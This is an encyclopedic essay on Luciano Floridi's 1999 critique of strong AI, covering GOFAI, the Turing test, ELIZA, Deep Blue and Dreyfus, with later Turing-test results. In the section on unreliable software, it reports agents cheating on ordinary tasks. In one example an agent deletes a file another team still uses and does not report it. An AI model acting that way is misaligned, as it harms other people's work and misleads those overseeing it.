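# Luciano Floridi's Philosophy and Computing (1999) and his early critique of strong AI

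## The book and the research programme it attacked

Luciano Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, is an Italian and British philosopher of information and digital ethics. He spent most of his career at Oxford before moving to Yale in 2023 to head its new Digital Ethics Center. Routledge published his textbook *Philosophy and Computing* in 1999, while he was a research fellow at Wolfson College, Oxford. In its fifth chapter, "Artificial Intelligence: A Light Approach", Floridi argued that the attempt to build a machine with human-like intelligence had failed, and that engineers should get particular tasks done by whatever means suit a machine.

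Floridi explains in the preface that *Philosophy and Computing* began as some planned editorial work on an earlier book, a guide to information technology for philosophers that he had written in Italian in 1996. The referees wanted more, a virus destroyed some of the files, and he missed two deadlines. The result was a new book that kept little of the old one beyond the general plan. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile page, *Professor Luciano Floridi*, also lists a 1997 book on the Internet from the Italian publisher Il Saggiatore. The 1999 volume appears to be his first on computing in English, since his earlier English book dealt with scepticism.

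Floridi wrote *Philosophy and Computing* for two kinds of philosophy student: those who needed enough technical literacy to use computers well, and those who wanted the background for a new branch of philosophy that he called the philosophy of information. Four chapters cover the digital revolution, the computer, the Internet, and databases and hypertext. The fifth, on AI, is the most partisan and the longest, at 86 pages, more than a third of the main text. Floridi admits in the preface that he aimed for an unbiased introduction but fell further short the closer he came to conceptual disputes, and he warns readers that by chapter 5 they will meet his own "neo-Cartesian" views.

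His stated purpose in the chapter was to redirect philosophers' interest in AI technologies, without debunking them. He points out that not everything logically possible is physically possible, not everything physically possible is economically feasible, and not every economically feasible product is useful. His example is the talking computer. He accepted that people would one day give spoken orders to their machines, but doubted that speech was a good way to tell a computer where to save a file, at least on a desktop machine. Throughout his discussion of AI, he distinguishes what is possible in principle from what can be built and what is worth building.

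Floridi put the whole chapter online for comments before publication. A rougher version, his typescript of *Artificial Intelligence*, is on the PhilArchive repository, and its wording differs from the printed text in places.

### Strong AI, GOFAI and light AI

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in 1980 to name a view he was attacking. In his sense, strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program has a mind, meaning that it literally understands things and has other mental states. He contrasted it with weak AI, the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

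Floridi uses "strong AI" more loosely, to mean the project of building computers and robots whose behaviour would at least match that of intelligent people in similar circumstances. His example is a machine that could pick out its owner's car in a busy street, drive it to the supermarket, park and lock it, and then work out that the keys are still inside and that it had better get help. A robot that did all this would satisfy Floridi's definition, but Searle could still deny that it understood anything. Evidence about what machines can do therefore bears directly on Floridi's version of strong AI but hardly at all on Searle's.

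GOFAI stands for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", a label that the philosopher John Haugeland coined in 1985 for the approach that treats intelligence as processing symbols by rules. Floridi applies it to AI "in its strongest version", so he uses the word for both the method (symbols and rules) and the ambition (human-level intelligence). He dates its start to the Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956, whose organisers had conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. He says it was dominant between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s.

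Floridi calls the alternative to strong AI light AI, or LAI. Its practitioners take a specific task and look for a way a machine could do it satisfactorily, without asking how a person does it. He describes strong AI, by contrast, as mimetic, meaning that it aims to copy human thinking.

### What the researchers believed

The fairest statement of the position Floridi attacked is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, published in 1976 as their Turing Award lecture. In their account, a symbol is a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure called an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of expressions and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Expressions can stand for objects, meaning that the machine's behaviour towards an object can depend on the expression for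 it. They can also stand for processes, which the machine can then carry out. An ordinary computer with a program in its memory meets this description.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system, properly organised, could act with the scope of human intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything that acts with that scope, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They offered this as an empirical claim, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and expected the evidence to come from building programs and from studying how people solve problems. The two methods informed each other. William Rapaport (2022) recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* that the Logic Theorist, an early program by Newell, Simon and a colleague that proved theorems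 in elementary logic, grew out of watching how people prove them.

In his opening section, Floridi refers readers of the printed book to the 1976 paper in a parenthesis but does not discuss it. He prefers to reconstruct the philosophy behind the programme himself.

### Computational materialism

Floridi assembles it from two older doctrines, each containing something that people trying to build thinking machines wanted and something they could not use.

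One is rationalist dualism, the tradition of Descartes, which holds that intelligence does not depend on a biological body. If that is right, God, angels, ghosts and computers could all in principle be intelligent. But dualists also hold that intelligence requires a mind, a personal inner life so developed that no plant, machine or animal could have one.

The other is materialist monism. On this view, intelligence is just a complex property of a physical body, and brain processes cause mental processes, which have no effect on the brain in return. Since inner life plays no causal role, other physical things, from animals to extraterrestrials to computers, might be intelligent too. But materialism also poses a problem for strong AI, because it treats intelligence as belonging to a living organism that moves, feels and interacts with others of its kind, and an engineered machine does none of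 this.

In Floridi's view, GOFAI's researchers conveniently took from dualism the idea that intelligence needs no biological body, and from materialism the idea that it needs no inner mental life. He calls the result "computational materialism" and compares it to the view of Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting. This leaves, in the typescript's words, "a brainless, mindless and lifeless cognitive system" that could nonetheless be intelligent.

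This is Floridi's reconstruction, and he quotes no AI researcher who reasoned this way. It also fits some of its targets badly. The doctrine that mental processes are side effects that cause nothing is epiphenomenalism, which philosophers more often class as a kind of dualism. And many philosophers who sympathised with AI were functionalists. They held that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a successful machine with the right organisation would have mental states of its own rather than be mindless. Searle named this claim strong AI. Floridi's description better suits an engineer who cared only about performance.

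To make the combination consistent, Floridi argues, GOFAI needed a chain of four terms:

intelligence = ratiocination = symbolic processing = computation

Ratiocination is explicit, step-by-step reasoning. The first link treats intelligence as reasoning, the second treats reasoning as symbol manipulation, and the third identifies that manipulation with what a computer does when it follows a program. A program is a formal description of states and the transitions between them, and any suitable engine can run it, whatever its material and whether or not it has a mind. If all three links hold, intelligence is just computation, so it too can run on any such engine. On this view, there is also nothing to inspect inside the machine except the program, so GOFAI's researchers needed a purely behavioural standard of success, which Turing's test supplied.

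### A reduction or an equation

Floridi accepts the chain as a simplification. He allows that scientists may model the brain as a device that takes inputs and produces outputs, and that such a model is often useful. He objects that for over twenty years (over thirty in the typescript) the researchers treated the chain as an equation, as though nothing was lost between the first term and the last. He thinks this leaves out several features of intelligence. Intelligence is individual, and no two intelligent minds are identical. It develops socially, within a culture, and when fully developed it needs a language or some other shared system of signs. It also draws on bodily sensation, know-how, emotion and common sense. He adds that even mathematical thinking does not reduce to algorithms.

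He makes these points in a few sentences, mostly without argument. The point about individuality is the weakest. Two computers that start with the same program and then store different experiences will also behave differently, so differences between minds do not show that minds do something other than compute. The social point is true of human beings, but it concerns how intelligence comes about. Someone who accepts the equation can agree that people acquire their intelligence from a culture and still hold that they acquire a set of computations.

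Floridi gives better support for his points about experience, the body and social context, because he returns to them later in the chapter with an argument. He reasons that a conventional computer can take account only of what its programmers have identified, marked off and turned into data. That is enough for a task with fixed boundaries. For something as open as ordinary conversation, the machine would need rules for every situation that might arise, and would have to be, in the typescript's phrase, "potentially omniscient". This is a serious argument about feasibility, but it depends on the premise that people must supply the relevant knowledge in a manageable form beforehand. It also leaves open whether having a body is part of intelligence or merely how humans get the information.

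On mathematics, Floridi first appeals to the authority of the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it a "malignant heresy" to suppose that deductive reasoning runs along a fixed track like a machine, since more than one conclusion follows from the same premises and the reasoner has to choose. This is correct, but Newell and Simon's programs were built to make such choices, using rules of thumb to decide which step to try next.

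In print, though not in the typescript, Floridi also mentions a stronger argument from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, without committing himself to it. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains a sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Lucas reasoned that a computer is such a system, that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and that the mind is therefore not a computer. Rapaport gives the standard objection, which is that Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. The system cannot prove its own consistency, and a human who claims to see that the sentence is true relies on the same unproved assumption. A second computer could also prove what the first one cannot. Rapaport reports that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

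### Rapaport's reply and Boden's distinction

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, wrote his paper as the "yes" half of a planned debate book. He names Searle and Hubert Dreyfus among his opponents, but his argument also applies to Floridi. Rapaport defines AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. Because computability is a mathematical notion, he argues, only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable. An example of such a proof in computer science is the one showing that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No such proof about cognition has won general acceptance, so Rapaport concludes that there is no good reason to expect AI to fail, with the possible exception of conscious experience.

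Floridi mostly lists things that computation seems to leave out, and by this standard such a list proves nothing. Rapaport also rejects the burden of proof that Floridi places on AI researchers. They need to show only that computation can reach the same results as human thought, not that the brain is a computer or that people think by computing. He applies this to a puzzle from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who asks how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change when someone slices one corner off a solid with flat sides. (On a cube the cut adds two corners, three edges and one face.) Most people find the answer by picturing the cut, and Sloman doubts that digital computers can replicate that kind of insight. Rapaport answers that they don't have to if they can find the answer another way. If he is right, defenders of human-level AI do not need Floridi's equation.

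Rapaport himself points out a weakness in his standard. "Cognition" is an informal notion, and nobody can give a mathematical proof about an informal notion without first replacing it with a precise one. The lack of a proof against AI is therefore less significant than it sounds, because neither critics nor defenders could prove their case for cognition as a whole. They can only take abilities one at a time and see whether programs can match them, and here the two men are closer than their conclusions suggest. Floridi grants in the typescript that thinking machines are logically possible, and he describes progress in AI as "a matter of degrees and of empirical trial and error". Rapaport's argument counts against the sweeping claim that algorithms can never capture mathematical thought, but not against the claim that GOFAI's methods were failing in practice. He says that he does not mean to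 suggest that the necessary programs would be easy to write.

The handbook chapter *GOFAI* (2014), by Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science, bears on whether Floridi described his target fairly. Boden considers it a mistake to use "AI" to mean only GOFAI, since symbolic AI is one approach among several, alongside connectionism (the study of neural networks), evolutionary programming and some kinds of robotics. She also distinguishes researchers' methods from their motives. Some researchers want useful systems and others want theories of the mind, but both groups draw on the full range of methods. Only some of the second group hope to build a machine that is intelligent in itself.

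Floridi's definition of GOFAI combines a method with an ambition, which makes it easy to infer from the method's failure that the ambition failed too. He can fairly answer that he limited the charge to AI in its strongest version and to the decades when that version dominated. Boden's distinction still exposes two problems in his account. Engineers who built useful symbolic systems without trying to copy the mind were already doing something close to light AI while working within GOFAI. Floridi also lists neural networks among the techniques of light AI, although researchers can use them to pursue the older goal.

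## ELIZA and the Turing test

The behavioural standard that Floridi attributes to GOFAI comes from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a parlour game. In the original game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

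In *Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi puts a computer and a woman in separate rooms and lets the interrogator reach them only by email, which replaces Turing's teleprinter. If the interrogator cannot tell from the answers which is which, the two count as interchangeable. Floridi calls this a weaker version of Leibniz's law of the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things with exactly the same properties are one and the same. The test requires only that the answers be similar enough to prevent a reliable identification.

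Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that these figures belong to a prediction about machines around the year 2000, separate from the standard for passing his test, and that a computer could fulfil the prediction while still losing most of its games. Floridi thought Turing "over pessimistic" in a superficial way and "definitely wrong" in a more significant one, basing both verdicts on a program from the 1960s.

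### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote and tested ELIZA between about 1964 and 1967. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program checked each typed sentence against a list of patterns, each with a rule for producing a reply. The reply could be a stock question, a platitude, or the user's own words with the pronouns changed. When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she mentioned her mother, it replied with a request to hear more about her family. The role of therapist suited this method because patients expect a therapist to turn questions back to them and volunteer nothing.

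People who used ELIZA soon became emotionally involved with it. Some practising psychiatrists thought it might grow into an almost automatic form of therapy, and Weizenbaum was astonished at how many users believed it was intelligent. Floridi points out that ELIZA contained no database of knowledge, and he compares its performance to getting through dinner at a college high table on stock phrases. He also says that feedback functions let the program "learn" to speak better, but this is too generous, because people improved ELIZA by editing its script.

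Floridi argues that ELIZA had no intelligence yet seemed able to "pass a decent version of Turing's test", so something must be wrong with the test. The weak premise is that ELIZA could pass. Weizenbaum's users were not playing the imitation game, since nobody had asked them to catch a machine and they had no human partner to compare ELIZA with.

### What happened when people ran the test

Floridi later acted as an interrogator himself, at the 2008 Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate human conversation. *Turing's Imitation Game* (Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, 2009) describes the experience. Each judge had five minutes to chat with two hidden partners at once. Floridi opened with "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" One partner, who turned out to be Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, replied that the conversation should not have mentioned bodily interactions.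 The other, a program called Jabberwacky, answered with a remark about living in eternity. Floridi then asked how many CDs would fit in the jewellery box in his hand, and the program failed again.

The three philosophers scored the machines at zero, but the winning program, Elbot, convinced three of the twelve interrogators that it was human. Floridi and colleagues blamed such mistakes on wasted questions like "do you believe in God?", where neither a yes nor a no helps the judge. They recommended questions that a partner can answer only by understanding their meaning and implications. They granted that ELIZA's tricks could fool someone in a highly specific context but failed completely in open conversation. They thereby withdrew most of the 1999 argument, because Turing's game is an open conversation.

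The Loebner contest ended in 2020 without anyone having won its grand prize (Jones and Bergen 2023). Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since run Turing tests on large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. They included ELIZA for comparison, so their results bear directly on Floridi's claim about it. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA fooled judges more often than GPT-3.5 did, partly because some judges thought it too bad to be a modern AI. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges who talked to one partner at a time took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

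Their 2025 experiments came closer to Turing's design. Each judge held two typed conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen tested two groups, university students and people recruited online, and fixed their analysis plan in advance. They prompted some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges picked GPT-4o, also without the prompt, in 21% of games and ELIZA in 23%.

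ELIZA's score means that judges identified it correctly 77% of the time, so it fell short of even Turing's modest forecast. Floridi was wrong to call the forecast pessimistic because of ELIZA's result, though he was right that no machine would fulfil it by 2000.

The journal PNAS published the study in May 2026. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes it as the first to find that judges in Turing's own set-up judged models to be human as often as they did actual people. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* covers the published version, which added a test of GPT-5 in 15-minute conversations. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, so the models' success does not depend on a five-minute limit.

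Other researchers have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, where the experimenters expected the language and culture to give the model away. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but the model met the passing criterion the experimenters had set beforehand. Human judges did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), telling humans from AI systems with 72% accuracy in group chats that included several of each. A machine can now pass Turing's test, but whether a particular one does depends a good deal on its prompt and on the format.

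### Mimetic ambiguity

Floridi has four objections to the Turing test, and he sees the history of GOFAI as a failure to overcome them. The first is what he calls the test's mimetic ambiguity. A machine's answers might become indistinguishable from a person's because the machine has reached the human level, or because the conditions of the test prevent the person from showing anything that the machine lacks. In the second case information is lost, as it is in a logic gate. An AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from the 0 which pair went in. Such a test would be a "blurring machine", and passing it would prove only that people can be made to look stupid.

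The reasoning is sound for any test that restrictive. Floridi argues that Turing's test is this restrictive. On his account, it allows only writing, and perhaps only yes-or-no questions. He says it also excludes requests for a personal opinion (of Picasso, for example) and anything that depends on context or implied meaning, and that the hidden players cannot ask questions or pretend to be someone else.

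Most of this list is a misreading of the 1950 paper. The remark about yes-or-no questions, with its mention of Picasso, comes from Turing's reply to critics who cite Gödel's theorem. He limits the questions to that form "for the present" because the mathematical result he is discussing concerns such questions. Elsewhere his interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of two five-digit numbers. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing says later that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In a longer example, the interrogator asks a poet whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and suggests that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, since Christmas is a winter's day. The poet replies that the interrogator can't be serious, because the phrase means a typical winter's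 day. The exchange depends on taste, context and implied meaning. The original game also involves pretending, which is the man's whole task.

The experiments are also evidence that typed conversation does not hide every difference between people and machines. Judges correctly identified ELIZA and GPT-4o as machines nearly four times in five, under the same conditions in which they picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it was compared with. If typed conversation hid every difference, they would have guessed at random with all three machines.

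A narrower form of the objection still holds: when judges go by manner, a pass is evidence of a convincing manner. The prompt made a large difference to GPT-4.5's success, although it added nothing to the model's knowledge or reasoning. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions a judge who chose GPT-4.5 with 87% confidence because of its "human vibes". A model cannot be more human than a human, so a score of 73% must partly reflect judges' mistaken ideas of how people write. Floridi and his colleagues made a similar point about wasted questions in 2009, and better questioning would at least reduce the problem.

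### The reductionist assumption

Floridi next objects that the test reduces intelligent behaviour to the processing of symbols. It does not check whether a computer can recognise sounds and patterns, so a computer could do well without being able to tell Picasso's *Guernica* from Raphael's *The School of Athens*. Yet Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Floridi replies that these fields involve much more than handling strings of symbols by rule, so the test cannot support such a broad conclusion.

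Turing did deliberately exclude sight, touch and voice, to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. He saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. But Floridi is too quick to infer the process behind the answers from their form. Typed answers consist of symbols whoever produces them, and a person may need eyesight, memory and experience of life to produce good answers. Turing did not assume that a machine could manage without senses either. A few lines after the sentence Floridi quotes, Turing suggests giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and then teaching it English.

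The objection still limits what passing the test can prove, and later research supports it to that extent. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken version of the test in which human judges classified dialogues correctly 73% of the time, so they could often detect machines in speech at a time when some language models could pass in writing. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, took the broader approach that Floridi's criticism calls for. They compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on three language tasks and three visual ones, such as detecting objects and estimating colours, and ran more than 72,000 tests with human and AI judges. Researchers can now test perception alongside conversation, and machines are improving at perception.

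### The linguistic fallacy

The third objection concerns language. Floridi argues that to play convincingly, a computer must command a natural language rich enough for ordinary conversation. Such a language is far beyond what dolphins or chimpanzees can learn, and mastering it already amounts to fully grown human intelligence. Computer scientists call such a problem AI-complete, meaning that solving it presupposes solving the whole problem of human-level AI. Anyone who supposes that the computer is fluent has therefore assumed what the test was meant to establish. Floridi adds that one could just as well argue in reverse that since a computer cannot be as intelligent as a person, it cannot be fluent.

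Floridi illustrates the point with an anecdote about Picasso. Some fascists visited Picasso and asked him about *Guernica*, "did you do it?" He answered, "No, you did." The painting shows the suffering of the Basque town that German and Italian aircraft bombed in 1937. The visitors were asking about the painting, but Picasso was referring to the bombing, so a listener who knows the grammar but not the history misses the accusation. Floridi asks whether a computer could understand such a dialogue, as it would have to if its language were good enough for the Turing test.

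The anecdote shows how much a speaker needs to know, but it does not show that the test begs the question. A driving examiner does not assume beforehand that a learner can drive, and the interrogator likewise assumes nothing about the machine's fluency and asks questions to find out. If fluency requires intelligence, then a fluent machine is intelligent and Turing's test is a good one. The charge of circularity is fair only against someone who imagines a machine passing and offers this as evidence that such machines can exist.

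Floridi's claim about fluency also conflicts with his use of ELIZA. He uses ELIZA to argue that a program with no intelligence can pass the Turing test, but he also argues that passing requires full human intelligence. He could reconcile the two by saying that ELIZA passed only an easy version of the test, but then its success would not count against a demanding one.

Later in the typescript, Floridi says that "our present computers will never achieve" fluency in a natural language. This has failed as a forecast about performance, because language models are now fluent. A defender of his view can either accept that these models are intelligent or deny that fluency requires intelligence, and Floridi has since done the latter.

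### Modal indeterminacy

Floridi's fourth objection is that Turing showed only that thinking machines are logically possible, which Floridi accepts. It is also logically possible for someone to guess correctly how many people used the London Underground on every day since it opened, but nobody makes plans on that basis. Floridi argues that only a constructive method counts in computer science, and after so many failures it seemed that true AI might not be feasible in practice.

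This was Floridi's best objection in 1999, and Turing would have agreed with much of it. Turing asked only whether there were "imaginable" computers that would do well, and he presented his forecast as a belief. But he also proposed a way to build such a computer. At the end of his paper, he estimated that sixty people could write the necessary program in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested building a simpler machine, like a child's mind, and educating it.

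Engineers have now supplied the construction Floridi asked for, at least for the test itself. His objection remains true of what Turing had shown in 1950, but it no longer gives reason to doubt that a machine can pass. Someone may still deny that a machine that passes is intelligent, but the objections about judges and perception are more relevant to that dispute, which is about what the test measures.

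### The argument from unreliable software

Floridi expected defenders of GOFAI to reply that they needed more time, and he answered with an argument about engineering. Software for cash machines often ran to more than 700,000 lines of code. The space shuttle's system had about 25.5 million lines and had taken some 22,100 person-years to develop. A human-level AI, he thought, would need billions of lines. (At the shuttle's rate, one billion would take almost 870,000 person-years.) A complex program can be in billions of states, any of which might contain a fatal error, so testing them all would take longer than the life of the universe. Correcting one error often introduces others.

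A perfect debugging program was also impossible, because it would have to predict whether any given program will stop. This is the halting problem, and Turing had proved that no program can solve it. Mathematical methods of checking software worked only for very small programs. Floridi concluded that a GOFAI system would be impossible to debug in principle and "never absolutely reliable in practice".

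The halting problem supports this argument less than it seems to, because it rules out only a single method that works for every possible program. Programmers can still prove that a particular program does what it should. The demand for absolute reliability is also too strict, since no human being would meet it. Turing distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine gives a false answer. He saw no reason why a thinking machine should be free of errors of conclusion. Floridi has breakdowns in mind, and says that a serious bug is, "like a stroke", the end of all behaviour.

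His estimate of the code assumed that people would write an AI's abilities line by line. Developers of language models write comparatively little code and use it to train a very large set of numerical weights, which hold most of the model's abilities. This avoids the impossible programming task, but nobody can check the weights as one checks lines of code. The typical failure has also changed, since the software now keeps running but does something its user did not want.

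Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free some space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

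Floridi's worry about erratic computers was therefore justified, but the figures do not fit his explanation. If unreliability simply followed from complexity, the most advanced systems would do worst, yet GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Developers can evidently reduce the problem, but a low rate on 25 scenarios cannot guarantee good behaviour in others, as Floridi said of testing in general.

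User reports suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, none of them verified. An automatic classifier rated 121 as severe and most of the rest as minor or negligible. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these complaints without knowing how many tasks went well. But they do show that people use such systems for real work despite their faults, much as they used the error-prone software of 1999.

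## Deep Blue, washing machines and robots: the case for light AI

Although Floridi had doubts about software, he thought that AI had achieved remarkable results, and he wanted to explain why it had succeeded at some tasks and not at others. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he gives five conditions for success. The task must be effectively computable, meaning that a computer could complete it by following exact instructions. It must also be independent of knowledge, of practical experience, of the body and of context. A task counts as independent of context if the context makes no difference to it, or if programmers can identify everything in the context that matters and put it into a form that the machine can process. Floridi defines the other three kinds of independence in the same way.

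Programmers who do this build a microworld, a restricted domain in which they have defined everything relevant in advance. Floridi holds that a computer never gets outside its microworld. Enlarging the microworld makes the machine more useful but also makes the limits harder to see, so users are more likely to run into them unexpectedly.

Tasks meet these conditions to different degrees. Noughts and crosses is at one end of Floridi's scale. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, which gives fewer than 20,000 arrangements, so a program can store the right reply to each. Floridi puts the number of alternatives in chess at about 10^44, too many for any computer to check, but the rules define which moves are legal and nothing is left to chance, so programmers can make steady progress. Laughing at a good joke is at the other end. A listener may need to know about politics,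 marriage or the person telling it, and nobody can list in advance what the next joke will require.

Floridi derives from this what he calls the paradox of GOFAI. The better a task meets the five conditions, the easier it is to build a machine for it, but the less we are inclined to call that machine intelligent. When a task meets them badly, we would expect a successful machine to be truly intelligent, but nobody is likely to build one. He argues that GOFAI's researchers started with the hard tasks, by assuming a machine that was already fluent in ordinary language. Light AI starts with the easy ones and goes as far as it can. Its method is stupefaction ("stupefication" in the typescript), recasting a task so that a machine can do it without intelligence.

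The paradox combines an engineering claim about whether a machine is feasible with a claim about what we are inclined to call it, which is a matter of habit, and possibly a bad habit.

### Flying without flapping

Floridi explains light AI through the history of flight. On his account, inventors had no success while they tried to build machines like birds, and succeeded once they separated flying from the way birds do it. He breaks the method into four steps:

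1. Identify the functions that matter in the existing system. (A bird travels through the air from one place to another.)
2. Describe those functions without reference to the existing system.
3. Work out the necessary and sufficient conditions for performing them.
4. Build a new system that meets those conditions.

A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, for instance, while an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from an engine. The Wright brothers still got the idea of twisting their wings for control from watching birds, so engineers can learn from the original without wanting to copy it.

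Another of his examples works less well. He says that image recognition proved intractable for GOFAI, whereas a computer can easily detect infrared radiation too faint for people to feel and display it as extra colours. Such a device shows its user more, but the user still has to recognise what is in the picture.

### How Deep Blue played

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in a second match in May 1997. Floridi describes its play as three operations. The computer listed the legal moves and possible replies, up to a limited depth. It scored the resulting positions on factors such as the remaining pieces and the king's safety. Then it chose the move with the highest score, assuming the opponent would try to minimize that score.

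Deep Blue could not have relied on speed alone. Floridi says that looking five moves ahead on each side generates half a quadrillion possibilities on average. At 200 million positions a second, a computer would need about a month to check them. Deep Blue used a form of alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it can no longer affect the choice of move. It also followed some lines much further than others.

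Floridi's figures for the machine that won include too few chess chips and too high a total speed. He gives it 256 chess processors, each searching two to three million positions a second, and a total of 50 to 100 billion moves in three minutes. The designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference list 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, or 480 chips in all, and an average of 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), which draws on a 2002 account by Deep Blue's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, gives a top speed of 330 million positions a second, or 59 billion in three minutes. Deep Blue could therefore have reached the lower end of Floridi's range only when running near its top speed, and could never have reached the upper end. Loose numbers were common at the time. Tech Monitor, for example,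 reported inconsistent figures of 200 million moves a second and 50 billion in three minutes.

These errors do not affect his argument, but the designers' emphasis on chess knowledge does. In their slides, the designers described chip speed as "secondary". They aimed to put every term that chess books use to evaluate a position onto a single chip. The finished evaluation combined about 8,000 features, and the team spent most of its time between the two matches designing, testing and tuning it. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the victory a success for brute force, as many people did in 1997, but Deep Blue supports Floridi's account better than that phrase suggests, because people had identified a large body of human chess knowledge and turned it into numbers.

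Floridi correctly predicted that computers would soon be unbeatable at chess. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the next generation's champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining only 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Kasparov has since written that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue.

### The argument with Dreyfus

Floridi considered Hubert Dreyfus an acute critic of GOFAI, but thought he was wrong to argue that computers could not play chess better than a grandmaster. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types. He argued that digital computers could manage only two of them, because the others required three human ways of handling information: awareness at the edge of attention, a sense of what is essential, and tolerance of ambiguity. He thought progress in those areas would have to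 wait for a different sort of computer, for which the only existing model was the brain.

Floridi finds three errors in this kind of argument. Dreyfus assumed that all AI must be mimetic, so he inferred what a chess program needs from how grandmasters think. A grandmaster may see the board as a whole and play by intuition, but this is irrelevant to a machine that plays in another way. Dreyfus also treated the five conditions as either met or unmet, although a task can meet them more fully as programmers improve their methods. Finally, he underestimated how well defined chess is.

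The charge of all-or-nothing thinking is a little unfair to Dreyfus, who said it was an empirical question how far rules of thumb could go in games like chess before they ran into difficulty. But he expected them to fail sooner or later, and he cited the lack of a computer chess champion as evidence. Floridi is right that this expectation rested on an account of human players. Others, including the AI researcher Seymour Papert, had objected long before Deep Blue. In an essay excerpted in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess.

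### Does the threshold of intelligence keep moving?

According to Floridi, Deep Blue was no more intelligent than ELIZA, and was "smarter" only because it could stupefy more. He quotes IBM's own website, which denied that Deep Blue used AI: "It doesn't think, it reacts." A contributor to the Humanist mailing list (*11.0028 Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, 1997) called the denial ridiculous, since few problems had been as closely identified with AI as chess. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, complains more generally that as soon as a program can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence.

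Floridi rejects the complaint. He says that chess is still an intellectual activity and that a human being will always need intelligence to play it well. People have simply discovered that computers can also play it by computation, and so without intelligence.

It is hard to see what performance could count against this answer if every success proves that the task could be stupefied and so needed no intelligence. Floridi can avoid this problem by using his five conditions to say beforehand which tasks are too open-ended, as he does for conversation and jokes. If a machine then did one of these well, he would have to credit it with some intelligence or admit that he had misjudged the task. He could reasonably admit this occasionally, but if he did so every time, he could not use the conditions to predict what machines can do without intelligence.

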